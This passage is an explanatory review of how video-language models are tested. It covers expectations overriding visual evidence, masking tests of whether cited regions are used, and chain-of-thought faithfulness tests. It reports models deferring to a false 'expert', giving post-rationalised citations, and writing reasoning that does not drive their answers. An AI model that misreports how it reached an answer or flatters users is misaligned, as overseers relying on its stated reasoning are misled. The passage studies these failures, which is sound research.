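A tester can measure the habit by pairing each contrary video with an ordinary one and giving credit only when the model gets both right. For example, a test might have 100 pairs in which the ball hits the dominoes in one video and misses them in the other. A model that always answers "yes" gets all 100 ordinary videos right and all 100 contrary ones wrong, so it scores 50% per video but 0% per pair. A model that always answers "no" gets the same scores. Random guessing would average 50% per video and 25% per pair.

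Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, write the paired score as

(100/N) × Σ c⁺ × c⁻

where N is the number of pairs, and c⁺ and c⁻ equal 1 if the model is right about the ordinary and the contrary video respectively, and 0 otherwise. Two of the models they tested come close to the pattern of the model that always expects the usual. VideoLLaMA3-7B was right about 97.6% of the ordinary videos and 14.9% of the contrary ones, which makes 56.3% per video but only 13.7% per pair. InternVL2.5-8B scored 98.8% and 13.1%, or 56.0% per video and 13.1% per pair.

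### PriorPair

These results come from PriorPair, a set of 828 pairs of clips that last four seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues keep 168 pairs for testing and use the rest to fine-tune models.

Some of the contrary videos show impossible events, such as a campfire burning underwater, a vase shattering before it falls, or a ball disappearing under a basket. For these, the model must decide whether the video is physically valid. Others show events that are possible but counter-intuitive, such as a foot swinging past a football or a hammer striking glass without breaking it. For these, the model must decide whether a named event, such as "The foot contacts the soccer ball", took place.

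To make a pair, experts first trimmed an ordinary clip to a single physical interaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro described what was visible, and the experts deleted from the description anything the clip did not show, along with explanations such as "falling due to gravity". For some pairs, the experts then made the contrary version by reordering the clip's frames or erasing an object. For others, video generators such as Kling produced new footage from a prompt that kept the scene as similar as possible. Three experts checked every pair.

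The table gives the paired scores of the ten models before any fine-tuning, with the categories pooled into the two kinds of conflict.

| | All 168 pairs | Impossible (127) | Counter-intuitive (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.7 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 27.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 39.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 13.7 | 3.9 | 43.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 13.1 | 5.5 | 36.6 |
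| Video-LLaVA-7B | 11.3 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Flash-VStream-7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 24.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Only the top two models did better than random guessing. A score below 25% usually means a model gave both videos in a pair the same verdict, although unreadable replies also count as wrong. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

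Several models did far better on counter-intuitive events than on impossible ones, but the questions about counter-intuitive events are easier. "Did the cup shatter?" names the event to check, while a model asked whether a video is physically valid has to work out what might be wrong.

The written replies often explain the anomaly away. When a race car left the track and hovered with no ramp in sight, a model called it a stunt jump. When a rubber duck turned into a live duckling, the reply described a rubber duck opening its beak. In another clip, someone worked a lighter that produced no flame, but the model reported one. When dominoes fell without being touched, GPT-4o described kinetic energy passing to them from the ball. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned VideoLLaMA3 on questions about physics, but it then gave a more elaborate account of a collision that never happened.

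A reply of this kind can go wrong in its description of the video or in the verdict it draws from that description. Zhao and colleagues separated the two for InternVL2.5-8B, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each description contained the decisive fact. For impossible events, only nine of the 127 descriptions (7.1%) did, and in six of those nine cases the model still called the video valid. Six cases are not strong evidence that the model argues against what it has just reported. In the other 118 cases, the description had already failed. For counter-intuitive events, 15 of the 41 descriptions were right, and only one of those led to a wrong verdict.

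So this model's errors arise mostly between the evidence and the written reasoning. When it described a near miss correctly, it nearly always drew the right conclusion. Zhao and colleagues attribute the bad descriptions to expectations overriding visible evidence, and point out that VideoLLaMA3 did report the gap between the ball and the dominoes when they asked about a single frame. But this is one example, and a gap is easier to notice in a still picture than in a moving one. The paired scores can't show whether expectations or poor perception caused the bad descriptions, because a model that can't see any difference between the two videos would also give them the same answer.

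### Failing to perceive and overriding

A model fails to perceive when its internal representation of the video lacks the relevant signal. It overrides the signal, as with the altered word problems, when the representation contains it but something else, such as the usual course of events, determines the answer. The distinction matters for repairs because changing a model's later stages might recover a signal that is lost there, but can't restore one that was missing from the representation.

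*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark built around this distinction. It has five tests, called probes. The researchers tested 12 models, though not every model on every probe. They attribute failures on the first two probes below to perception and failures on the other three to overriding.

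| Probe | Task | Best model | Humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | Name one of six camera movements | 24.3% | 98% | 16.7% |
| Cross-frame integration | Answer when each frame shows about a fifth of the picture | 19% | 92% | not given |
| Video sycophancy | Reject a false claim by a self-described expert | 78.9% | 89.6% | 50% |
| Language-only shortcuts | Give the order of cooking steps after the clip's segments are rearranged | 69.1% | 94.9% | 25% |
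| Temporal expectation | Notice reversed, shuffled, cut or mixed footage | 30.6% | 97% | none |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on every probe except cross-frame integration, where GPT-5-nano led on the questions about time. The other models often scored far lower. On the rearranged cooking videos, they scored between 13.6% and 24.5%, below chance, because they tended to choose the recipe's normal order. Across the rearranged, blank and unrelated videos in that probe, the normal answer accounted for 56% to 70% of each model's errors, compared with 2.6% of human errors.

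The last probe gives the clearest evidence that the difficulty is with time. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of added objects, colour shifts and other spatial anomalies, but only 30.6% of temporal ones. In one clip, water flows backwards out of a cup and up into a beaker, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported anything odd. The same probe includes clips with a missing step. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, but when asked to describe only what was visible, it added nothing in just 38% of cases. People scored 82% and 78% on these two tasks, so they also occasionally fill in missing steps.

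#### Evidence from inside a model

Low scores could come from either cause, so Sethuraman and colleagues trained deliberately simple linear classifiers to read a fact about the video from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activations. If a classifier succeeds at one stage of the model and fails at a later one, the fact has become harder to read in between.

For the direction of time, they used 1,300 clips, each played forwards and backwards, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 73.1% on the output of the vision encoder, the part that turns frames into numbers for the language model. It scored 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, 51.4% at layer 18 and 53.0% at layer 26. Accuracy fell less for camera motion, from 39.3% at the encoder to 34.2% in the late layers, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

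Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the direction of time and then overrides it, but never encodes camera motion. The claim about camera motion is too strong, because the classifier's 39.3% accuracy is well above the 25% expected by chance. The classifier's success at the encoder shows that the frames contain the direction of time, but the model may not have computed it, because the classifier received the features of all the frames in order and could compare early frames with late ones itself. The fall in accuracy between layers 9 and 18 is better evidence, since the classifier received the same kind of input at each of those layers. But the fall shows only that the signal faded or took a form that a linear classifier can't read, not that an expectation about melting candles or pouring water overrode it.

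In an experiment that bears more directly on overriding, Sethuraman and colleagues replaced a real video with random noise and measured how much the same model's prediction of its next word changed. They used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 1.98 with a neutral question, such as "What is happening in this video?", and 0.10 with a question that listed the steps of a recipe and asked for the last one, so the video had almost no influence once the prompt suggested an answer. Part of the drop may come from the form of the question, because an open question allows many more first words than a choice between listed steps.

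The sycophancy result is the hardest to interpret. Ten of 11 models rejected the false claims less than half the time, but this could reflect either deference to the supposed expert or a tendency to agree with everything. The test can't distinguish the two because, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge, they did not run a matching set of true claims. Their data already contain a true statement for each false one, and scoring each pair together would remove the ambiguity.

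#### Evidence from answers

Testers who can't inspect a model's internals can check its perception separately. Zhang and colleagues gave five models candidate answers to accept or reject. With the video, every model accepted correct answers at least 64 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Without it, the gap shrank to 11 points or less for the open-source models. The models could therefore perceive the relevant details in the video, so poor perception doesn't explain their other errors on those clips.

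The kind of mistake a model makes is also informative. *TempCompass*, an existing video benchmark, contains 95 clips that are played backwards. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that when six of seven models got these clips wrong, they named the forward event about twice as often as they would have if their errors were random. For example, models shown a construction film in reverse, so that the building appeared to be demolished, answered that it was being constructed. A model that got no useful information from the video would have spread its errors more evenly, unless it guessed from what usually happens.

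*ArrowGEV* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mark when an event such as "opening a door" happens, then played the clip backwards so that the door closed. The model still marked a stretch of video that overlapped with the door's movement. It had found the movement but missed or ignored its direction, though asking when an event happens implies that it does happen.

### Confounds and their controls

Edited or generated footage can contain artefacts such as flicker or distortion, so a model might call a video invalid because it looks fake, without noticing the broken law of physics. The three experts who checked PriorPair looked for these artefacts, and the check on written descriptions gives no credit for merely calling a video unnatural. Artefacts also can't explain the low scores above, because they would make the contrary videos easier to spot. They are a greater worry after fine-tuning, when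 a model has had hundreds of chances to learn what edited footage looks like. A stricter control would put the ordinary videos through the same software without changing what happens in them.

Playing a clip backwards avoids most artefacts, since both versions contain the same frames, but some clips look natural in either direction. In an experiment for *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten people judged 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones, so people also tend to judge that a clip is playing forwards. Accuracy was lowest for back-and-forth movements, at 61.1% compared with more than 80% for other kinds of motion, and the benchmark leaves these movements out. A model's score on reversed clips is hard to interpret without a human score on the same clips.

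A model might also fail because backward footage is unlike anything in its training. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* tested this by separately changing the order of the frames and the position codes that mark each frame's place in time. Models could process reversed footage when the frame order and position codes agreed, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures.

Finally, the frames a model receives may miss the decisive moment. Zhao and colleagues gave most models 16 frames per clip, about one every quarter of a second, and a foot can touch a ball and leave it between two frames. The experts confirmed that the event was visible in the full video. Showing people the same 16 frames would test whether those frames are enough.

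The problem is worse in REVEAL's cross-frame probe, which replaces every frame with four partly hidden copies, using up a model's frame limit four times as fast. Sethuraman and colleagues therefore cut single images into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%. Four frames are well within any model's limit, so the models received every quarter but failed to combine them over time.

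## Masking the part of the video that the reasoning cites

Some video models cite a part of the video at each step of their reasoning. A step might include the question of where the baby is, a description of the baby, a time span, and the corners of a box in the frame. A reader can go to that moment in the video and check whether the box contains a baby. This makes invented events, such as a collision that never happened, much easier to catch. But it checks only whether the written reasoning matches the cited evidence, and the model may still have reached its answer some other way.

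In an example from Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a video shows a baby and a dog, and the question is what the baby does as the dog walks away. A small model had to judge the option "crawl to the dog". In its chain of thought, it correctly marked the baby with a box in three frames. When the researchers blacked out all three boxes and ran the model again, its answer didn't change.

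### Correct citations and used citations

The same problem occurs when language models cite documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It would write the same thing if it had already known the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also causally influenced it.

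One experiment found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports lower rates from a controlled reproduction. The researchers counted how often a model cited a passage whose only connection to the claim was four words they had pasted in. The baseline model's rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four datasets, so no single figure describes a model in general.

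### The self-citation test

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy test a model's citations in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original video, and record its answer and every region it cites.
2. Black out those regions and run the model again from the start.
3. Restore the video, black out boxes of the same sizes at random positions in the same frames, and run the model a third time.
4. Take the answers that were correct in the original run, and find the share that became wrong under each mask. This share is the flip rate. Subtract the rate for the random boxes from the rate for the cited boxes.

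The result is the cite gap:

cite gap = flip rate (cited boxes) − flip rate (random boxes)

The model writes a new chain of thought in each run, but the test scores only the answer. The test works on any video because the model supplies the regions to mask, so nobody has to annotate the evidence.

The random boxes are a size-matched control. They are needed because a black rectangle can disturb a model whatever it hides. Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, masked regions of still images that annotators had marked as important. GPT-4o changed its answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 85.7%, which seems to show that Qwen relied more on those regions. But when the researchers masked irrelevant regions instead, the rates were still 58.0% and 75.5%. The difference was 16.7 points for GPT-4o and only 10.2 for Qwen, which reverses the order. (All four rates are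 probably too high, because a reworded answer could count as a changed one.)

#### A worked example

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy turn each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, one per option. Suppose a model gets 200 items right, four on each of 50 questions. Masking the cited boxes flips 24 of these answers and masking random boxes flips 10, so the flip rates are 12% and 5%, and the cite gap is their difference, 7 points. If 6 answers flip under both masks, they cancel out, leaving 18 that flip only under the cited mask and 4 that flip only under the random one. The gap is then (18 − 4)/200, or 7 points.

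The researchers use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much of the gap could be luck. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap. They repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The test is paired because each question keeps both of its outcomes, so a question whose outcome changes easily under any mask adds little noise.

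The researchers draw whole questions rather than single items because items from the same question share a video and may flip together. If the 22 flips in the example were independent, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. If instead the 18 flips came from six questions with three flips each, and the other 4 from two questions with two each, the interval would widen to about −0.5 to 14.5 points, and the gap could be zero. In the researchers' own data, drawing whole questions made almost no difference.

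An earlier test on a larger model shows why confidence intervals matter. In *Open-o3-Video*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write times and boxes in its reasoning, and rewarded it for pointing to the right ones. Its accuracy on 150 questions was 68.7%. This fell to 66.0% when they removed the two frames nearest each cited time, and to 68.0% when they removed the same number of frames at random. They conclude that the cited evidence was informative, but they give no confidence interval, and the two reduced scores differ by only three questions. Even if those three were the only answers that differed between the two conditions, a 95% interval for the difference would reach zero.

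### Simulated and real videos

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained models with two to three billion parameters to cite evidence on two benchmarks, CLEVRER and NExT-QA. CLEVRER has simulated videos of simple coloured objects colliding, and NExT-QA has real footage of everyday scenes. The table pools results from the models tested on each benchmark. It also includes three tests that mask something other than the cited boxes.

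| Masked region | Flip rate | Flip rate, control | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 (4.5 to 6.0) |
| CLEVRER, annotated evidence boxes | 14.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 (6.7 to 8.5) |
| CLEVRER, decisive object in every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% | 49.5 (47.9 to 51.1) |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| NExT-QA, named entity in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 (3.9 to 5.6) |

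Masking the cited boxes flipped about twice as many answers as the control on CLEVRER, but hardly more than the control on NExT-QA. Each result pools five models, but not the same five. However, a single model trained on both kinds of video showed the same contrast, with a cite gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

Checking the citations alone would not have revealed this difference. On NExT-QA, the researchers ran an object detector on each cited frame and counted a hit if the overlap between the model's box and the detector's box was at least half of their combined area. The models scored hits 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes of the same size. On CLEVRER, the models trained on its videos scored hits 76% to 78% of the time.

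The NExT-QA boxes are less accurate than their agreement with the detector suggests. The detector belongs to the same family as the one that drew the training boxes. One of the researchers checked 301 steps by eye and found the box on the named entity in only 52% of them. Inaccurate boxes do not explain the small gap, though, because the gap was still between −0.1 and 1.1 points where every box matched the detector's.

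Masking the cited boxes flipped only slightly more answers than the control, and two features of the dataset don't explain why the gap is so small. Some NExT-QA answers do not depend on the video, so no mask could flip them. But among the answers that flipped when every frame was black, masking the cited boxes flipped 4.5% and the control flipped 3.9%. Four in five items concern a wrong option, and a correct "no" seldom flips, but the gap was only 0.7 points on the correct options alone.

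The control could have hidden a larger gap, because NExT-QA boxes are big and the random boxes covered nearly 40% of the cited area on average. Even when the random boxes missed the cited area completely, though, the gap was at most 0.6 points. A cite gap also can't exceed the flip rate for the cited boxes, so no control could have raised the pooled gap above 2.3 points.

A positive gap may not show that a model relies on the object it cites. CLEVRER scenes are sparse, so a random box usually covers bare floor, and hiding any object might do more harm than hiding floor. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore looked separately at items where the random box landed on another object. For the four models trained on CLEVRER chains, the gap was still 3.4 to 8.3 points. For the fifth, trained only on NExT-QA, it fell from 3.0 points to 0.7, with an interval that included zero. That model's boxes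 hit the named object only 15% of the time, so its original gap showed only that objects mattered more than floor.

### Unused, or visible in another frame

A small cite gap may mean that the model did not use the cited region, or that it did use the region but found the same content elsewhere once the region was hidden. The second explanation is plausible on NExT-QA because a cited region typically covers two of the 16 frames that the model receives, while the detector finds the named entity in 14 of them.

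If a tester hid the yellow car at the two-second mark, a model could measure its width just as well in another frame, so the cite gap would be small even for a model that always measured. The car's speed at two seconds would make a better test because it depends on the frames around that moment.

In their entity-track test, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy deal with this by masking every entity named in a chain-of-thought question, such as "Where is the white dog?", as well as the boxes it cites. They use the detector to find each entity in all 16 frames, then black it out along with the cited boxes. The control masks boxes of the same sizes in the same frames, but away from the entity.

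In the two models tested, masking the entities named in the reasoning flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. On correct options, the rates were 18.0% and 7.6%. The effect was about as large when the named entities did not appear in the question, so it did not depend on the model copying them from there. It also remained when the control boxes mostly covered other entities in the scene.

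The answers therefore depended on the things the models named, which is evidence that the citations were related to the answers. But this result does not show that a model used the cited box when that box was visible. The model might have taken the information it needed from another frame and chosen a frame to cite afterwards.

Two further results bear on this, but neither settles it. If the entity's presence in other frames were the whole explanation, the cite gap should grow when the citations cover more of the frames that show it. It did so in only one of five models. When the researchers blacked out the cited boxes, the models usually named the same entities but repeated the original box in only 14% to 17% of steps, compared with 52% to 55% under the random mask. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy consider this consistent with the models finding the content elsewhere. However, most of the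 new boxes were in the same frame as the blacked-out box, so they are poor evidence that the models found the content in a different frame.

Still images avoid the problem of repeated frames, and the gap between targeted and random masking can be very large there. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a test on V\*, a benchmark about fine details in images. Masking the regions to which a model paid most attention cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking as many random regions cut it only to 77.7%. The test chose the targeted regions using the model's internal attention, not citations in its reasoning.

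Even on still images, models vary greatly in how much they depend on the chosen region. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that can ask to zoom in on part of an image. They secretly returned a crop of the same shape from somewhere else. On V\*, DeepEyes scored about the same with the right crops (83.3%) as with the wrong ones (83.8%). Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it often recognised that the crop was wrong and kept asking until it reached its limit. When the researchers forced models to answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal.

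### Why the training labels predict the result

The difference between CLEVRER and NExT-QA is unsurprising given how Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy made the training examples. Each CLEVRER question comes with a small program that computes its answer from a full description of the scene. They ran these programs and turned the steps that picked out an object or event into citations. The boxes therefore mark what the program needed to reach the answer, such as the two objects in a collision.

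NExT-QA has no such programs, so a larger model wrote the reasoning. It received the question and the correct option, and wrote two to four observations, each naming something visible in one frame. A detector then drew the box. One of the researchers checked 100 chains and found that 92 only located and described things. For example, a chain might mention a white dog and a baby but not what either did or why.

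The researchers also used each chain twice, once with the correct option and the answer "yes", and once with a wrong option and the answer "no". The steps were identical in both, so a model could not learn the answer from the steps alone. It had to compare them with the option or go back to the video. The training did not make the answer depend on the particular box.

The trained models wrote similar chains of reasoning. One of the researchers read 100 of them and judged whether the steps, if true, would support the model's verdict. They did for 50 of the 79 correct verdicts (about 63%) and 13 of the 21 wrong ones (about 62%). Verdicts with supporting steps were therefore correct about as often as verdicts overall.

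The labels may not be the only cause, because the two benchmarks also differ in how long the evidence stays visible and in the format of the citations. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest separating these possible causes by training on CLEVRER with the looser kind of chain, and on NExT-QA with citations that follow an entity through the whole video.

### Limits of masking

These cite gaps all come from models with two to three billion parameters, and the entity-track test covers only two of these models. The researchers did not test any released model that cites video evidence. Their intervals account for variation in which questions were chosen but not for chance differences between training runs.

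Black boxes are also unlike anything in ordinary footage, and the control corrects for this only if a box is equally disruptive wherever it is placed. A black box that follows a baby across the room still shows where the baby went, so the entity-track test may understate how much the model relied on seeing the baby. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the first problem by using two kinds of edit, one that replaces frames with black and one that replaces them with frames from another video. It also measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer before and after each edit, which can reveal a loss of confidence too small to change the answer.

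The self-citation test checks whether the cited region was necessary. Checking whether it was sufficient would require hiding everything else. Jin and colleagues show that the two can differ. They asked models when an event happens in a video, such as someone fixing a doorknob. When they moved the event's frames to another point in the video, three publicly released models gave the new time 15 to 21 points more often than the model they were built from. But hiding those frames reduced the three models' confidence in the correct answer by no more than it did for the original model, after subtracting the effect of hiding as many other frames. The released models were better at finding the event but didn't need its frames any more than the original model did.

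Finally, a positive cite gap does not show that the model used its chain of thought to reach its answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy masked the annotated evidence in CLEVRER for models that write no chain. The gap was 6.3 points for the untrained base model and 6.7 to 11.9 for the trained ones, compared with 6.2 to 9.4 for the models that do write chains. A model can therefore depend on the right part of the video and cite it without the citation affecting its answer. They did not run the entity-track test on a model without chains, so the same may be true of the entities named on NExT-QA. Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, tested the citations themselves by scrambling the coordinates as four image models wrote them. Accuracy fell by less than a point on every benchmark except one about counting.

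## Testing what the written steps do to the answer

Scrambling coordinates as a model writes them changes its reasoning but not its evidence. A tester can also delete or corrupt any other step in a chain of thought, or insert a false one. The video and the question stay the same, so if the answer changes, the cause is either the edit or ordinary variation between runs.

Lanham and colleagues established this kind of test for language models in 2023. They altered chains of thought in several ways, including planting mistakes in them, and checked whether the final answers changed. They also found that a model can reach its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave GPT-4 random steps, which barely hurt its performance on addition.

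### What an edited step can show

Suppose the model has written in its chain of thought that the yellow car is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide. A tester changes the 58 to 70 and lets the model continue from there.

| The model's reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2.94 m | The answer follows from the written steps |
| 2.44 m, with a remark that the width is 58 pixels and not 70 | The model noticed the error and corrected it openly |
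| 2.44 m, with no remark | The answer came from something other than the written step |
| 1.8 m, with no remark | The answer came from the usual width of a car |

The silent correction to 2.44 m is right, and the model may well have got it from the video. But the chain gives a width of 70 pixels and the answer needs 58, so a reader can't tell where the answer came from. The reply of 2.94 m follows from the chain but is wrong about the video. Only the open correction satisfies both input faithfulness and chain faithfulness. A tester who records just the final answer can't distinguish it from the silent one.

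### RFEval

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) sets out criteria that treat silent and open corrections differently. A passage's stance is the answer it supports. An output is stance-consistent if each part either has the same stance as the text before it or identifies a specific flaw that justifies the change. The reasoning has causal influence if inserting a false argument changes the stance of the model's subsequent reasoning or of its final answer.

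Write o for the output without the insertion and o′ for the output with it. Let χ equal 1 if an output is consistent and κ equal 1 if the insertion had an influence, and let both be 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score for one problem is then

RF = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

In the car example, 2.94 m scores 1, even though it is wrong. The 2.44 m given without comment scores 0, because nothing explains the switch away from 70 pixels. Oddly, the formula, taken literally, also gives 0 to the best of the four replies, in which the model points out the error and returns to 2.44 m. That output is consistent, but its reasoning and answer support the same width as before, so κ is 0.

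The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven subjects, from mathematics to law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for one wrong answer, and GPT-5 screened the results. Han and colleagues placed the argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They scored only the cases where the argument opposed the model's original stance.

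Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the cases failed. Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The most common fault was an unexplained change of stance after the insertion. A lack of causal influence caused fewer failures, so the strange treatment of open corrections can explain only some of them. The gpt-oss models tended to change stance immediately after the inserted argument. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often changed stance at the end, giving a final explanation or answer that departed from the reasoning they had just written.

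Models scored 70.2% on legal decisions but only 28.1% on mathematics and 24.2% on writing code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair a mathematical error to finish the problem, and often does so silently, whereas a legal argument can support several conclusions. For code, a program's stance depends on whether it passes a set of tests, so an honest attempt with a bug can look like an unexplained change of stance.

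Accuracy did not predict these faithfulness scores. After adjusting for differences between models and subjects, the correlation between the two was 0.09, with an interval that included zero.

It is hard to insert text into the reasoning of commercial models, some of which check it for edits. When Han and colleagues put the argument into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as if the user had written it.

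### Steps that make no difference

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, avoided this obstacle by asking the question again in a new prompt. They collected a model's chain of thought, deleted one sentence, and gave the model the question and the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the original answer when the model is given only that sentence and the question. The test doesn't require access to a model's internals, so they could run it on 16 models, including commercial ones, on up to six tasks.

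Deleting a sentence of the reasoning rarely changed the answer for most of the general-purpose models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, a deletion changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to produce the same answer 98.2% of the time. On medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer after 1.7% of deletions. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative if the model also does about as well without writing it. By contrast, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on school mathematics with a chain of thought and 2% without, yet deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning the model needs to write something but no particular sentence matters.

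One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was asked to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

At the other extreme, deletions changed 88.3% of the answers that OpenAI's o4-mini gave about film reviews. This looks more like a fault in reading the replies than genuine reasoning, which is how Basu and Chakraborty interpret it. Given the whole review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would do so about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies would explain this, and if the software counted them as changed answers, they would inflate necessity too. A similar fault occurred elsewhere in the study. Correcting the software that read Claude's answers on a news-sorting task raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and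 cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

Faults of this kind raise necessity, so they don't cast doubt on the low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude. But the model sees the question again each time and can probably classify a short review without any reasoning. A low figure therefore shows that the model could reach its answer without a given sentence, though that sentence may still have influenced the original answer.

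Basu and Chakraborty also examined the layers of a small DeepSeek-R1 model as it solved 15 mathematics problems. Its leading candidate for the next word settled by layer 7 of 28, which they take as a sign that the model had fixed its answer before the reasoning could affect it. But a model runs through all its layers for every word it writes. When it writes the answer, even the early layers have access to the chain of thought, so an answer that settles by layer 7 may still depend on the written steps.

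Deletion and insertion tests can rank the same models very differently. Both studies tested two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Deleting a sentence changed more than 91% of their answers in school mathematics, but they scored 33% and 31% on the mathematics problems in *RFEval*. Both results may be right, because a model's answer can depend on its own steps even if the model discards a planted error without mentioning it. The two problem sets also overlap only partly.

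### Unneeded steps can be sincere

Suppose a model works out the car's width twice. It divides 58 by 135 and multiplies by 5.67 m, then checks the result by multiplying 58 pixels by 0.042 metres per pixel. If either calculation is deleted, the other remains and the answer stays the same, so neither step is necessary. But the model may have used both, and a careful person might well write both too.

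GPT-5.4 gave four reasons when it assessed a review that contained the words "very, very slow". It noted that slowness is a flaw, that the tone is critical, that extreme slowness is bad, and that the reviewer is dissatisfied. Each reason supports "negative", so removing any one of them still leaves three. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to "positive" on the same review when the sentence about "very, very" strengthening the complaint was removed, which gave it a much higher necessity score but is a reason to trust its answer less.

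Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a calculation. If a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them, so they argue that necessity is at most 1/k. Rearranging gives

k ≤ 1 / necessity

For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, this means at most 1,000 routes. They read it as at least 1,000, which would indeed be absurd. But two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as the car example shows, so the calculation isn't evidence against redundancy.

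One of their own experiments suggests that how much a model appears to depend on its reasoning varies with how many of its reasons support the same answer. They wrote reviews that contained either a single clue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Three models they had classed as decorative changed their answers after 3% to 18% of deletions on the single-clue reviews, and after 28% to 35% on the conflicting ones.

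A better test is to make the same change in every calculation that leads to the answer. If the tester changes 58 to 70 in both calculations and the answer becomes 2.94 m, the answer depended on the written steps, even though the model needed only one of the two calculations. If the answer stays at 2.44 m, redundancy in the written steps can't explain it, because neither calculation now gives 2.44 m. The model might instead have measured the video again.

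### Editing the words and the images separately

Some models zoom in on parts of an image as they reason, so a tester can edit the written steps and the image crops separately. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. They used GPT-4o to insert one mistake that favoured a wrong option into the written steps, and to repeat it wherever the steps mentioned the same fact. In a separate test, they replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the image that barely overlapped the original.

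The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* and on two sets of very high-resolution images.

| | Words edited | Crops replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\* | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V\* | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

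All six effects of editing the words were statistically significant, but none of the effects of replacing the crops were. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning. Wang, Peng and colleagues also found that wrong crops made no difference to DeepEyes on V\*.

However, the two edits are not equally strong. The edited text gives a specific wrong answer, such as "black" for a green cart, while the wrong crop usually shows something irrelevant. The model also still has the full image. A fairer comparison would use a crop that shows a black cart.

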